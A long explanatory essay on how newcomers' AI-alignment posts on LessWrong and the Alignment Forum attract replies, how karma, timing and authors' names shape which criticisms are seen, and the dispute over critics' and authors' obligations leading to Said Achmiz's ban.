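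During a debate in the comments about ways to limit an AI's side effects, Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and another researcher switched to private messages. Shah estimated that they understood each other about five times faster than they would have by exchanging long comments, mostly because they replied immediately, but also because they could leave out any justification the other didn't need. The transcript would have been of little use to anyone else, and Shah doubted being able to follow it two months later. Shah published a summary afterwards, which gave outsiders the conclusions but not the argument behind them.

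These researchers had a way to get the same value with less effort. Ines does not have that option, and their choice leaves her worse off because the people best able to find her mistake are having their discussions where she can't see them.

Some respondents objected to the karma scoring. One did not want it to pull their research taste towards the average taste of LessWrong, which they didn't rate highly. They also disliked the division between Alignment Forum members and everybody else, because it is hard not to notice who has higher status.

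Shah's main reason was different. Most people on the two sites, Shah thought, shared a set of assumptions about AI safety that Shah did not. Shah first associated these with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then switched to the neutral name "viewpoint X" and listed some of its features:

- a strong focus on extremely superintelligent AI;
- a strong focus on utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it;
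- an expectation that any idea should connect, by a chain of logical steps, to a full solution;
- a preference for exact precision over methods that tolerate errors;
- a "security mindset", roughly the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail.

Shah found most of these reasonable in moderation and disagreed mainly with the emphasis on precision and on utility functions. The shortage of people with a similar outlook put Shah off. A critic who starts from different assumptions is less likely to say anything useful to the author, who may still feel obliged to answer.

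Shah offered three pieces of evidence that viewpoint X was dominant. Apart from newsletters and a retrospective, all of the last 20 or so posts on the Forum seemed to Shah to come from that viewpoint, and Shah could hardly remember a comment that did not. In Shah's series on how AI systems might learn human values, the chapter giving Shah's own view got fewer upvotes than most of the material leading up to it. All three pieces of evidence rest on one person's classification of a small number of posts, and later chapters of a series may lose votes because readers drop out. But Shah was well placed to judge, and another respondent independently thought the list of Forum members represented viewpoint X better than it represented the field.

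If Shah was right, a newcomer's chances of a useful reply depended on their subject as well as their skill. Ines's theorem, which had an exact definition and an agent with a goal, would have suited the Forum of 2019 well. A newcomer who posted a rough training method that usually makes systems easier to switch off would have found fewer people who cared whether it worked.

All these answers come from people who used the site, so they leave out researchers who never visited. At least one respondent suspected that Dai was really asking about people who commented less. Dai suggested that the LessWrong team run a proper survey.

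Dai thought that many researchers underestimated what they could gain from commenting. In *Forum participation as a research strategy*, also from 2019, Dai reported that their own best ideas had come from participating in mailing lists and forums, and recommended commenting as a way to do research. Dai argued that people who read in order to comment notice which background knowledge they lack and keep up with other people's work, and that an argument they make in reply to one post sometimes applies much more widely. Dai credited this habit with producing updateless decision theory, an influential account of how an agent should choose, which combined partial ideas from several discussions. Dai also suggested that organisations could pay researchers to spend most of their time commenting.

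In the cost model, Dai argues that *V* is larger than people think, because it includes what commenters learn, and that *C* falls with practice. The argument is strongest for people like Dai, who work outside institutions and have no colleagues nearby. Dai admitted to possibly being "an extreme outlier" in finding comments easy to write. One reader objected that many fields have plenty of ideas, and that the useful work is showing that one of them holds up, which takes long stretches alone. Dai agreed that the advice wasn't for everyone. It may be more useful for predicting who will comment than for deciding who should. Ines is more likely to hear from another independent researcher than from someone at a large laboratory.

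There is little evidence from more recent years. When the LessWrong team invited general feedback at the end of 2023, one user still complained that votes favoured a simplified version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's views and that a growing share of senior users could not be bothered to engage with arguments. Another, who did alignment work professionally, found the site far better than years in academia. A third said that comments on new posts usually got a response, but comments on posts more than two weeks old often got none, which made careful late comments feel wasted. That would make specialists' replies even rarer, since they may take more than two weeks to get to a long proof. Users volunteered these impressions in an open thread, and they show only that some of the complaints from 2019 persisted.

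### Newcomers and first replies on other sites

Larger studies exist for other online communities. *Talk to me* (Arguello et al., 2006) followed 6,172 messages in eight newsgroups on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and reported that 27% got no response. Newcomers were less likely than others to get a response. *Membership Claims and Requests* (Burke, Kraut and Joyce, 2010) took a separate sample of 11,889 newcomers' opening messages from 99 newsgroups and found that 39% went unanswered.

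The disadvantage also appears on a very different kind of site. *Behavior Toward Newcomers and Contributions to Online Communities* (Pethig, Hoehle and colleagues, 2025) found that newcomers' posts on mydealz, a German site where people share bargains, got roughly 30% fewer comments than other deals with similar features. In October 2016 the site began placing a one-line notice above the comment box on each newcomer's first deal, asking readers to help with tips or just say thank you. Comments on newcomers' deals then rose by 54% relative to the trend for everyone else, which more than closed the gap.

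It is harder to establish whether a first reply keeps newcomers on a site. Burke and colleagues found that 45.5% of newcomers who got a reply posted again, compared with 16.7% of those who did not. Joyce and Kraut had found a smaller difference in 2006. In their data, 39% of newcomers without a reply posted again within three months, and a reply was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a reply, because people who write good messages and are keen to take part will tend to get more replies and would also be more likely to return without one.

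The notice on mydealz avoids this problem because the site introduced it for all newcomers at once, whatever their talent or enthusiasm. It raised the share who posted another deal within a year by 3.7 percentage points, from 38%. Pethig and colleagues note that this is about a third of the effect Joyce and Kraut reported, and conclude that non-experimental studies probably exaggerate how much replies matter. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because about 94% of the newcomers' deals in the study had at least one comment. The notice mostly brought more and friendlier comments to deals that would have had some anyway, whereas Joyce and Kraut compared getting a reply with getting none. Going from no replies to one may well matter more than going from twelve to eighteen.

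The extra comments did not make the newcomers better at finding bargains. Their later deals were no more popular than before, offered no larger discounts and were no more likely to include a price comparison. Pethig and colleagues found that the comments had become nicer but contained no more information about how to write a good deal, which they considered a plausible explanation. A friendly welcome may persuade Ines to write a second post, but she will probably need a substantive reply to make it better than her first.

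Harsh first reactions may do less damage than newcomers fear. *Predicting length of membership in online community "Everything2" using feedback*, which studied almost ten years of data from a site for user-written articles, found that feedback on a person's first contribution was the best predictor of how long they stayed. One negative response made no significant difference, but a run of them did. The study doesn't show how an author at −12 on LessWrong will behave, and that score usually takes several downvoters, so it may feel more like a run than a single response.

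None of these studies covers LessWrong, and none separates substantive replies from the rest. Readers can judge a bargain in seconds and a Usenet question in perhaps a minute. If the effort of judging a post deters replies, newcomers with long technical posts should do worse than newcomers on those sites, because readers are not only unsure about the author but also need much more time to find out whether the post is good.

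### What an author can change

The best evidence on how to attract replies comes from two experiments by Burke and colleagues. They reposted old newsgroup messages from new accounts, so that the posters appeared to be newcomers, with or without changes to a sentence or two. Very few people noticed that the messages were reposts.

In one experiment, researchers posted 263 messages to 93 groups. Adding a sentence such as "I've been reading here for the last month" raised the number of replies by 46%. Claiming a personal connection to the topic, such as a relative with the illness a group discussed, made no significant difference. In the other experiment, with 300 messages in 100 groups, a specific question raised replies by 55%, while a vague one did no better than no question. For example, the researchers ended a message about cooking with chicken feet either with a request for other good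 recipes, which told readers what the author wanted, or with a remark about wondering whether others had used chicken feet, which did not.

Ines could apply this by replacing "I'd welcome any thoughts" with "Can a system satisfy Definition 1 and still stop its operators from switching it off?" Readers would no longer have to work out what would help her. They could go straight to the weakest point of the post, and anyone who tried to answer the question would have a good chance of thinking of the second program. The experiments counted replies of every kind, so they don't directly show that specific questions bring more substantive replies, but that is a fairly safe inference when the question is about whether a claim is true.

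The sentence about having read the site is less likely to help. In the larger sample of unaltered messages, it was associated with a smaller increase in replies in technical groups than elsewhere. It worked because it suggested effort, and Burke and colleagues worried that it would stop working if everybody learned to use it. Language models can now add such a sentence to any post. Ines would do better to rely on the comparison with earlier shutdown work, which she needs for the moderators anyway.

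Arguello and colleagues found that messages in simpler language and on the group's topic got more replies. This is a correlation, and clear writers may differ from others in many ways, but plainer language is easier to read, so there is good reason to expect it to help.

Nobody has tested the remaining suggestions. Ines should state her main claim early, as the moderators ask. She should also keep the definition on the first page, move the proof to an appendix, and tell readers which parts they can judge without it. In the invented example, anyone who wanted to attack the definition would then need about 25 minutes instead of six hours. Finally, she should leave readers with an unsolved problem they care about, as experienced authors on the site advise. A respondent to Dai's question had noticed that musicians get few comments when they post a finished piece online and more when they ask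 for help. The respondent thought their own posts on LessWrong had met with silence because the posts looked finished.

The day she posts matters too. Of the Usenet threads that ever got a reply, 96% got one within 24 hours, and LessWrong's front page also favours new posts. If a day or two passes without a reply, she would do better to look for a critic herself. In 2023, authors with at least 100 karma could use a button in the editor to ask the LessWrong team for feedback on a draft, and usually got it within a day or two. A newcomer can earn some of that karma by commenting on other people's posts, which also teaches her who works on problems close to hers. She can then send one of those people a link and a single question about Definition 1. Kosoy's post got its first public attention because Kosoy mentioned it to a colleague on a call.

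## How votes and well-known names decide which criticisms are seen

Suppose the question about Definition 1 works, and Ines's post gets fifteen comments within a few days. Many visitors will read only the first few, which the site puts at the top because of their karma. Ines will read all fifteen, but she will also be tempted to judge how serious an objection is by its score. Whether she should do so depends on what the score measures.

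### Quality, agreement and exposure

A comment can have a high score because it helps readers judge the post, because readers agree with it, or because many people saw it. These three often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

Readers could learn a lot from a comment that argued, for new reasons, that off switches are the wrong thing to study, even if they still disagreed with it. They would learn little from a comment saying that an AI system which resists being switched off would be dangerous, because almost everybody on LessWrong already agrees.

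The effect of exposure is harder to notice. Suppose the counterexample about the second program appears on the fourth day, when few people are still reading, and the remark about danger appears in the first hour. Both comments start at 1 point, and all votes are ordinary votes worth one point.

| Comment | Readers who see it | Share who upvote it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample, fourth day | 20 | 50% | 11 |
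| Familiar remark, first hour | 300 | 10% | 31 |

Readers of the counterexample were five times as likely to upvote it, but its score is about a third as high. A total can also hide disagreement, since fifty upvotes and thirty downvotes give the same total as twenty upvotes and no downvotes.

Agreement votes only partly help readers tell agreement from quality. On the EA Forum, which adopted the same system, most comments with high karma also have high agreement scores. Voters may be rewarding what they already believe, good comments may be right more often, or both scores may grow with the number of readers.

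Neither score corrects for exposure. The ten highest-scoring posts on the EA Forum in 2022 were all about the effective altruism movement itself, although such posts received less than a third of that year's karma. Almost any reader there can have an opinion about the movement, but few can judge a technical result. Ines's theorem therefore has fewer potential voters, as does any objection to its proof.

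### A coin flip under seventeen posts

In February 2012, a LessWrong user said in a chat channel that the first comment under the site's top posts often began with "upvoted", and suspected that such comments attracted more votes. Someone else suggested instead that some posts make people want to upvote them, and a few of those people also announce it.

In *LW anchoring experiment* (2013), the pseudonymous writer gwern reported a test of the idea. Gwern opened a second account and wrote some genuine comments with it so that it would look like an ordinary user's. After publishing a post, gwern flipped a coin and used the second account to comment "Upvoted" for heads or "Downvoted" for tails, followed by a stock reason such as "just enough math" or "not enough math". Gwern never voted on the post with that account. Gwern also invited eight other frequent authors to do the same with their posts,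 and recorded each post's karma after 30 days.

| | Planted praise | Planted criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 8 | 9 |
| Mean karma of the posts | 44 | 21 |
| Mean without one outlier | 33 | 21 |
| Median without the outlier | 22 | 19 |
| Estimated mean karma of the planted comments | −0.3 | −6.4 |

The outlier was a very popular post with 120 points. Gwern compared the two groups with a rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, so an extreme value gets no extra weight. If the planted comments had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 11% of the time, or 20% of the time with the outlier removed.

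That makes the result suggestive at most. Without the outlier, the two medians are almost the same, and the remaining gap between the means comes largely from three praised posts that scored 49, 50 and 62. The posts had different subjects and authors, and seventeen coin flips may not have spread the strong ones evenly. Every post got a planted comment, so the experiment could not show whether praise raised scores or criticism lowered them. Gwern had planned to continue for a year but lost interest after about six months.

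Gwern also tried a Poisson model, which made the difference look almost impossible to explain by chance. But that model assumes that the variance of scores within a group equals their mean. The criticised posts had a mean score of 21, so most of them should have fallen within about five points of it. They ranged from 9 to 45, so the rank test is more reliable.

Gwern argued that the result was still some evidence for an effect, because a study this small could reach statistical significance only if a throwaway comment had an absurdly large influence. The argument is reasonable, but it also means that the estimated size of the effect is unreliable.

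The clearest finding is that readers largely tolerated planted comments of bare praise but voted planted comments of bare criticism well below zero, although both were equally empty. Gwern concluded that LessWrong was hostile to poorly thought-out criticism but not to "fluffy praise". This is mildly good news for Ines. If an unknown account dismisses her theorem without a reason, readers will probably vote the comment down, though the experiment can't show whether they would do the same to a veteran. The downvotes also complicate the main result, because LessWrong hides comments with very low scores and many later readers of the criticised posts may never have seen the criticism.

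### The effect of the first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, report a much larger experiment, whose results are less likely to be due to chance. They randomly altered the first rating on comments at a news site similar to Reddit. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explained why the team had to intervene in the voting. A highly rated comment may collect more upvotes because readers are following the crowd or because the comment is good. If the researchers assign the first vote at random, quality can't explain the later difference in ratings.

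The next person to see a comment with an added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see a comment without an added vote, and its final score was 25% higher on average. An added downvote also attracted more downvotes, but it attracted even more upvotes from people who apparently wanted to correct it, so the final score barely changed. Taylor and the others found little sign that the added votes had drawn in a different type of voter. At least part of the effect came from the same kinds of people voting differently.

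A 25% increase is small for a typical LessWrong comment. It would raise the final score of the counterexample in the earlier example from 11 points to about 14, whereas a single strong vote from a reader with 1,000 karma adds 6. In a small thread, an early strong vote may therefore affect a comment's score more through its own weight than by leading other readers to imitate it.

Voters may imitate each other more on LessWrong than on the news site. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, points out that LessWrong makes highly rated comments more visible, which the news site did not. Turner also thinks that a reader who sees a total of +25 will feel more pressure than one who sees a single extra vote. But MIT News reports that herding on the news site appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, and not under economics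 or information technology. A thread about a theorem on off switches may have more in common with economics or information technology.

The finding about downvotes may not apply here either, because people can correct a bad score only if they see the item. Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head moderator, wrote in reply to Turner that a post at −5 disappears by default even from the page that lists all posts. Habryka often strong-upvotes posts and comments that seem to have annoyed somebody by accident, then removes his vote once other readers have upvoted them, but a post that drops to −5 overnight depends on someone like him happening to find it.

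If votes influence later votes, two equally good comments can end up with very different scores. Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* describes an artificial music market in which researchers compared how well songs did when listeners chose independently and when they could see earlier choices. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. If comments work the same way, Ines can learn something from a score far above or below the others, but very little from the order of the ten in the middle.

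LessWrong displays a comment's author, karma and agreement score above its text. Turner proposes hiding both scores for the first hour and moving the scores and the author's name to the bottom. Habryka's main objection is that people have to choose what to read. Habryka reads perhaps a tenth of the items on the page and uses the scores to pick them. One user turned on a setting that hides such information, lost much of the motivation to read anything, and turned it off after about a week. Habryka was more open to hiding the scores of new comments for a while, because a post has few enough comments that people can find the new ones anyway.

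A high score can also attract criticism. Two readers told Turner that they look harder for a serious flaw in a highly rated post or comment. One expected more karma for finding it, and the other worried that the mistake would mislead more people. Readers are therefore more likely to rebut a mistaken objection at the top of Ines's page than the same objection at the bottom. For the same reasons, an obscure post like hers attracts fewer of these fault-finders.

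### Karma compared with the annual review

LessWrong's annual review offers a rough check on karma, because users vote on older posts after they have had time to find out which were useful. After the first review, of posts from 2018, readers compared the review votes with the posts' karma. The correlation was 0.355, which means karma could predict about 13% of the variation in review votes. Without one post that voters had marked down heavily because of who wrote it, the correlation rose to 0.425 and the share to 18%.

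One reader thought the two measures rose together up to about 150 karma but no longer did above that, as would happen if popular posts kept gaining votes merely for being popular. Another saw a good fit throughout except for three posts. The voting rules may also have inflated the scores of the most popular posts, because until June 2018 every vote counted at the voter's full strength.

The EA Forum held a similar vote, its Decade Review. *Karma Police*, a post arguing for better ways to rank the Forum's content, compared the review's top 150 posts with the top 371 by karma adjusted for the Forum's growth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47. But over half of the review's 150 posts were missing from the karma list, and the calculation gave each an arbitrary rank of 1,000. The correlation therefore depends heavily on that number and mostly reflects whether a post made the karma list.

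For later years, the published results cover turnout and rankings, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with karma.

| Posts from | Written | Nominated | Reviewed and in the final vote | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 168 | 333 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | – |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 363 |

These figures come from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. Only about 4% of the posts written in 2024 reached the final vote. A good post that nobody noticed at the time is unlikely to be among them, so the review can't show the most serious errors in the karma given to newcomers' posts.

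Exposure also raises the correlation between karma and review votes, because people can vote only on posts they have read. Suppose readers think equally well of two posts, but 400 people have read the first and 40 the second. If a quarter of each post's readers give it one point of karma when it appears, the first post gets 100 points and the second gets 10. If one reader in twenty takes part in the review a year later and gives the post four points, the first gets 80 points and the second gets 8.

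| | Read by | Karma from readers | Review voters | Review points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First post | 400 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Second post | 40 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Karma predicts the review score perfectly here, but both scores measure only how many people read the post. In practice, good posts attract more readers because people recommend them, so readership partly reflects quality, though the correlation doesn't show how much.

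The people who decided a post's karma also have a large say in the review. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first one, and 59 did. In the 2022 review, 121 of the 333 voters had that much karma, and they cast 56% of the votes. In the next two reviews, the team weighted votes by each user's strong-vote power. According to Raemon (2024), in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, the first review hid authors' names and shuffled the posts, but the team has since mostly moved away from this.

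But the review could also understate the correlation, because nominated posts tend to have fairly high karma, and a correlation calculated over a narrow range of scores is usually lower than one calculated across all posts. So the true relationship could be stronger or weaker than 0.355. There is no yearly vote on comments, so there is even less evidence about whether the objections with the most karma were the best ones.

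### Late comments and deep replies

Early comments can get more votes because most of a post's readers arrive early. Suppose 200 people read Ines's post on the first day and the number halves every day after that, for a total of about 400. A comment posted in the first few minutes could reach all 400, while one posted at the start of the fourth day could reach only about 50. If a tenth of the people who see a comment upvote it, the early comment gains 40 points and the late one gains 5. The real gap would probably be larger, because the early comment would already be at the top of the page by the fourth day.

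This puts specialists at a disadvantage. Someone who takes three days to work through the proof will comment later than people who read only the introduction, even though Ines may need the specialist's comment most. She can partly make up for the delay by adding a good late objection to her post, so that new readers see it first.

Research on Reddit suggests that a comment's place in the discussion is closely related to its score. Fang, Cheng and Ostendorf (2016), in *Learning Latent Local Conversation Modes for Predicting Community Endorsement in Online Discussions*, trained neural networks to sort comments from three Reddit communities into eight levels of karma. One version used no text and relied on when each comment appeared, how deep in the thread it was, whether the original poster had written it, and how many replies followed. It scored between 47 and 51 on an accuracy measure with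 a maximum of 100, compared with 11 to 17 for guesses based on how common each level was. Adding the comment's text improved the best model by only one or two points.

The study shows that someone could predict much of a comment's score without knowing what it said. The wording could still matter a great deal. Good comments attract replies, so the number of replies partly reflects quality, and the software of 2016 understood text poorly. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of being early.

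Fewer people vote on comments deep in a thread. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) explained the decision to ban a prolific critic and described a pattern in that critic's threads. A critical question posted directly under an article usually gets upvotes, because readers seldom downvote them. The author answers, the critic replies, and fewer readers vote at each step. About three levels down, nearly all the voters are moderators or members of a very small group of extremely active users. If the moderators don't vote, the scores of the critic's replies rise and those of the author's fall. If they do, scores swing widely, because everyone involved has a powerful vote.

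Suppose Ines gets into such an exchange with a critic who has 10,000 karma. Two other users with the same karma strong-upvote the critic's last reply and strong-downvote Ines's. A strong vote at that level is worth 9 points, so the critic's reply rises from 2 to 20 and hers falls from 1 to −17. Two voters have left the replies 37 points apart and have probably also pushed her total karma below zero, which would limit her to one comment a day.

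Ines can't see who voted, so she might well conclude that LessWrong as a whole has rejected her answer, even though almost none of the hundreds of people who read the post got this far down the thread. The vote count would at least show her that the score comes from two or three votes.

Habryka wasn't certain of this account. Votes are anonymous even to the administrators, who look at them only when they suspect serious abuse, so Habryka was inferring the pattern from the scores. Habryka was also defending a controversial ban, and the moderators were among the voters in these disputes. The general point needs less evidence, because fewer people read replies deep in a thread, so each strong vote there counts for more. It is less clear how often the remaining voters side with the critic in threads that don't involve this user.

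### How names affect attention

LessWrong shows a commenter's name before the comment. Habryka told Turner that the name may be the most important sign of a comment's quality, and that it helps readers follow a conversation, for example by showing when the post's author is replying. Others have worried about the name's influence. In a discussion of *LessWrong anti-kibitzer*, an early tool that hid names and scores, one user thought it silly for a site about rationality to show a post's author before its content. Readers can still hide usernames in their account settings.

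Names have a more direct effect on the Alignment Forum. When a member replies from the Forum to an outsider's comment on LessWrong, the software moves that comment to the Forum. The administrators say most outsiders' comments get there this way. An outsider's objection therefore reaches the Forum's readers mainly when a member wants to answer it. This may favor mistaken objections that have an interesting rebuttal over correct ones that leave members with nothing to add.

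The selection of posts is also less deliberate than it looks. An author who asked whether the moderators had rejected some unpromoted posts or simply missed them was told that they had more likely missed them, and one moderator admitted to choosing posts haphazardly. A lack of promotion therefore doesn't mean that the moderators judged Ines's theorem to be weak.

The effect of names is hard to measure on LessWrong itself because well-known users may write better comments. A controlled comparison needs the same text under different names. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) made one in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by two members of their own team. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42 citations.

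A journal's editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some invitations named no author, and reviewers who accepted these invitations then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
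| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks for how well its evidence supported its conclusions, although the text was identical. Huber and colleagues doubt that the reviewers were doing Smith a favour, since Smith would not learn who wrote the reports. They think it more likely that reviewers expected a famous economist's paper to be good and that this expectation affected how they read it.

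Other invitations named an author. Of the people who answered, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua, and 30.7% when it named nobody. The difference between the last two figures could easily be chance. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name before accepting were milder than those who learned it later, and Inoua's remaining disadvantage compared with anonymous review was not statistically significant.

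These invitations resemble LessWrong more closely, because people there see the author's name before deciding whether to read. They suggest that a famous name brings more readers and kinder judgements, while an unknown name may not do much worse than no name. Famous authors still compete with Ines for readers' time, so she loses some readers to them.

One paper with one pair of authors can't show how large the effect usually is. Few commenters on LessWrong are as famous in their field as a Nobel laureate, and the two names may have suggested differences other than prominence. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts attributed to authors from more and less prestigious countries and universities, and found only weak evidence of bias. Personal fame may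 be a much stronger cue than an affiliation.

*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers wrote a smaller share of the articles at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names than at conferences that hid them, even after adjustment for the conference's size, age and reputation. The two kinds of conference may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the result is consistent with the finance paper's.

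All three studies are about authors, and nobody has run the equivalent test on critics by posting the same objection under a famous and an unknown name. If the effect carries over, readers would overrate a veteran's objection to Ines's theorem and dismiss a good objection from another beginner too quickly.

### When to trust an expert's verdict

Favouring a well-known name is sometimes reasonable. One reader told Turner that it is rational to think a claim more likely to be true if the writer has been right many times before. Ines doesn't have time to check every objection equally carefully, so it makes sense to start with the one from somebody who has studied shutdown for ten years.

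Suppose an expert judges correctly 80% of the time whether an objection succeeds, and an ordinary reader 60% of the time. If eleven ordinary readers judge independently, their majority will be right about 75% of the time, which is still worse than the expert. With twenty-five independent readers, the majority will be right about 85% of the time, which is better than the expert.

But if the twenty-five see the expert's opinion first and copy it, their majority will be right only 80% of the time, as often as the expert alone, because their seemingly separate votes reflect a single judgement. Another reader made this objection in reply to the point about track records, arguing that people who vote according to what others think add nothing of their own and that their votes mislead the next reader. This reader suggested counting votes differently if the voter had already seen the scores.

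Copying an expert's view does less harm when several experts take part. If three experts who are each right 80% of the time judge independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, and readers can see when they disagree. If only one takes part, nobody with comparable knowledge is there to catch that expert's mistakes, and everyone else's votes make them look like a consensus. Many specialists told Wei Dai in 2019 that they had little time for commenting or preferred to talk in private, so threads on newcomers' posts are likely to have only one expert. Three experts help less if they all share the assumptions that Rohin Shah called viewpoint X, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

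Track records are also hard to check in this field, because conceptual alignment work can't be tested against outcomes the way weather forecasts can. A researcher's reputation for being right therefore depends largely on whether other people found the arguments convincing. On LessWrong, the visible part of that reputation is karma, which comes from the same kind of votes that readers are trying to interpret.

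How much a commenter's name should count therefore depends on the objection. Once somebody has described the second program, Ines can check for herself whether it satisfies her definition, so it doesn't matter who thought of it. If a veteran writes that theorems of this kind have never been useful, she can't check that quickly. She has good reason to take the claim more seriously than if a stranger had made it, but she should also ask which theorems the veteran has in mind and where they failed.

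## What critics and authors owe each other

If Ines asks the veteran which theorems failed, the veteran may never reply. Ines will also have to choose whether to reply when somebody questions her definition. LessWrong's users have argued for years about whether an author must answer every objection and whether a critic must do more than ask questions. The dispute peaked in August 2025, when Oliver Habryka imposed a three-year ban on Said Achmiz, a prolific commenter known for short and persistent questions.

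### How one question can mean three things

Critics who demand clarification ask for something missing from the post, such as a definition, an example or a step in a proof, without claiming that the author is wrong. Critics who object claim that part of the post is false or unsupported and give a reason. Critics who dismiss the post treat it as unworthy of attention and give no reason the author could examine.

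Suppose a reader asks Ines, "What counts as interfering?" She could take the question in any of these ways:

| Ines reads it as | The reader would mean | A good answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| A demand for clarification | "I couldn't find or follow your definition" | One sentence restating Definition 1 |
| An objection | "Your definition misses some ways of interfering" | A proof that it covers them, or a new definition |
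| A dismissal | "You haven't thought about the most basic thing" | Nothing she could say about the theorem |

If Ines guesses wrong and just repeats Definition 1 to a reader who has thought of the second program, she will seem to be dodging. She may also guess wrong the other way and spend an evening defending the definition to someone who only needed to scroll up and read a paragraph they had skipped.

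Critics can have innocent reasons for being vague. One experienced user explained under the ban announcement that a reader who suspects a fatal flaw, but isn't sure, gains little by writing up the argument. People soon forget both the post and the rebuttal if the critic is right, but an embarrassing comment stays up if the critic is wrong. A quick "clarifying" question is safer, so a polite question may well stand in for an objection that the critic didn't dare to make.

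### Short criticism of long posts

In 2019, LessWrong users debated whether critics owe an author a certain amount of effort. One user had complained that long, careful posts attracted brief, casually written criticism, and that this discouraged people from writing more of them. The user cited two comments on another author's post. That author replied that neither was a good example. He had asked one commenter to copy the remark from Facebook, and the other was his roommate, who had discussed the subject with him at length.

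Both comments were friendly, but a stranger could not have known that. Another participant observed that regular users learn that a blunt comment carries little personal meaning, while a new member, who reasonably expects people to speak as they do elsewhere, sees it as an attack.

Supporters of the complaint argued that, under the site's norms, low-effort praise looked foolish and low-effort criticism looked clever, so even a good post drew mostly negative comments. In their account, the comments corrected a few mistakes for readers, but the author then stopped writing.

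The main opponent answered that effort has no value in itself, and that a one-line comment showing a long, well-referenced post to be wrong does more good than the post. Someone objected that this hardly ever happens, and that commenters more often think they have spotted an obvious error when they haven't. The opponent linked seven short refutations but agreed that such comments were rare. Nobody counted the mistaken ones, so the exchange didn't settle which kind is more common.

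A more careful defence of effort compared it to an old proposal against spam, in which sending each email requires a little computing time. Checking whether a criticism is right takes work, but anyone can quickly see whether the critic put effort into it. This filter would fail in Ines's case, because the question about the second program fits on one line. One participant also pointed out that readers are less likely to notice muddled thinking in a post that looks thorough, so the filter would protect the wrong posts.

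Several people proposed instead that critics be asked to be honest about how much effort they had made. A critic could begin with "I haven't read all of this, but the definition on page 1 looks wrong to me." That takes five seconds to write and helps Ines judge how much weight to give the remark. One writer of long posts said that even hasty criticism was better than no response, and was annoying only when the post had already dealt with the point.

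### Habryka's argument for the ban

Habryka says that he spent around a hundred hours in almost every one of the seven years before the ban trying to change how Achmiz commented. Moderators had given Achmiz several warnings, and in 2023 they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka argues that the harm came from a pattern across many threads and that no single comment was bad enough to show it. The argument has four premises:

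1. Asking is cheap. A critic can pose a question or complain about a vague definition without defending any claim.
2. Answering is expensive. Habryka's "best guess" is that a reply most readers will accept takes about five times as long to write as the critical comment did. He did not measure this.
3. Silence looks like defeat. Nobody minds if a critic disappears, but people expect authors to defend what they have published.
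4. Nothing stops the questions. Readers seldom downvote them, and few people vote further down a thread.

One persistent critic can wear out almost any author, however good the post is. Habryka compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody shuts down a website by flooding it with requests that take little effort to send. If a question takes five times as long to answer as to ask, a critic who spends an hour a day on questions uses up five hours of authors' time.

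He grants that mathematicians ask such questions all the time. In a seminar, someone may politely ask how the speaker got from one lemma to the next, without saying whether they are confused or have found a gap. But the audience can hear their tone. People who keep asking questions that the speaker answers easily, or who clearly see a flaw but only hint at it, lose the audience's respect, and eventually somebody asks them to interrupt less. On a forum, readers come and go, so hardly anyone sees the pattern well enough to object.

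The argument depends mostly on the premise about silence. If authors could stop replying without consequence, it wouldn't matter how much longer answers took than questions. Habryka supports the premise with a 2020 comment in which Achmiz said that authors are always obliged to respond to simple requests for definitions or examples, and that those who don't "should be interpreted as ignorant". Moderators and authors rejected this at the time, but most authors never saw that discussion, and Habryka thinks each new question from Achmiz implied the same obligation again.

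Habryka fears two outcomes for the site, and these fears motivate the argument. In the first, which he calls the "sneer attractor", critics sneer but never quite say what is wrong. Each reader fills in a favourite complaint, so the group seems to agree even though its members don't share a view, and people stop offering new ideas. In the second, the "LinkedIn attractor", members protect one another's reputations and nobody says anything negative in public, so outsiders can't find out whose work to trust.

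Habryka agrees with Achmiz's defenders that Achmiz's comments helped keep LessWrong from becoming a site of mutual praise. He banned Achmiz because he thought the comments also pushed the site towards sneering, which worried him more. Both fears come from watching other websites, and the ban announcement doesn't measure how close LessWrong is to either outcome.

### The case against the ban

Zack Davis replied in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026), which is about 18,000 words long. Davis is a friend of Achmiz and has published more than a hundred posts on LessWrong. He once emailed Achmiz about a passage that readers kept misunderstanding. Achmiz rejected one rewrite after another, until Davis cut an analogy he was fond of and the passage became clear. Davis thinks most people would have noticed his attachment to the analogy and told him it was fine.

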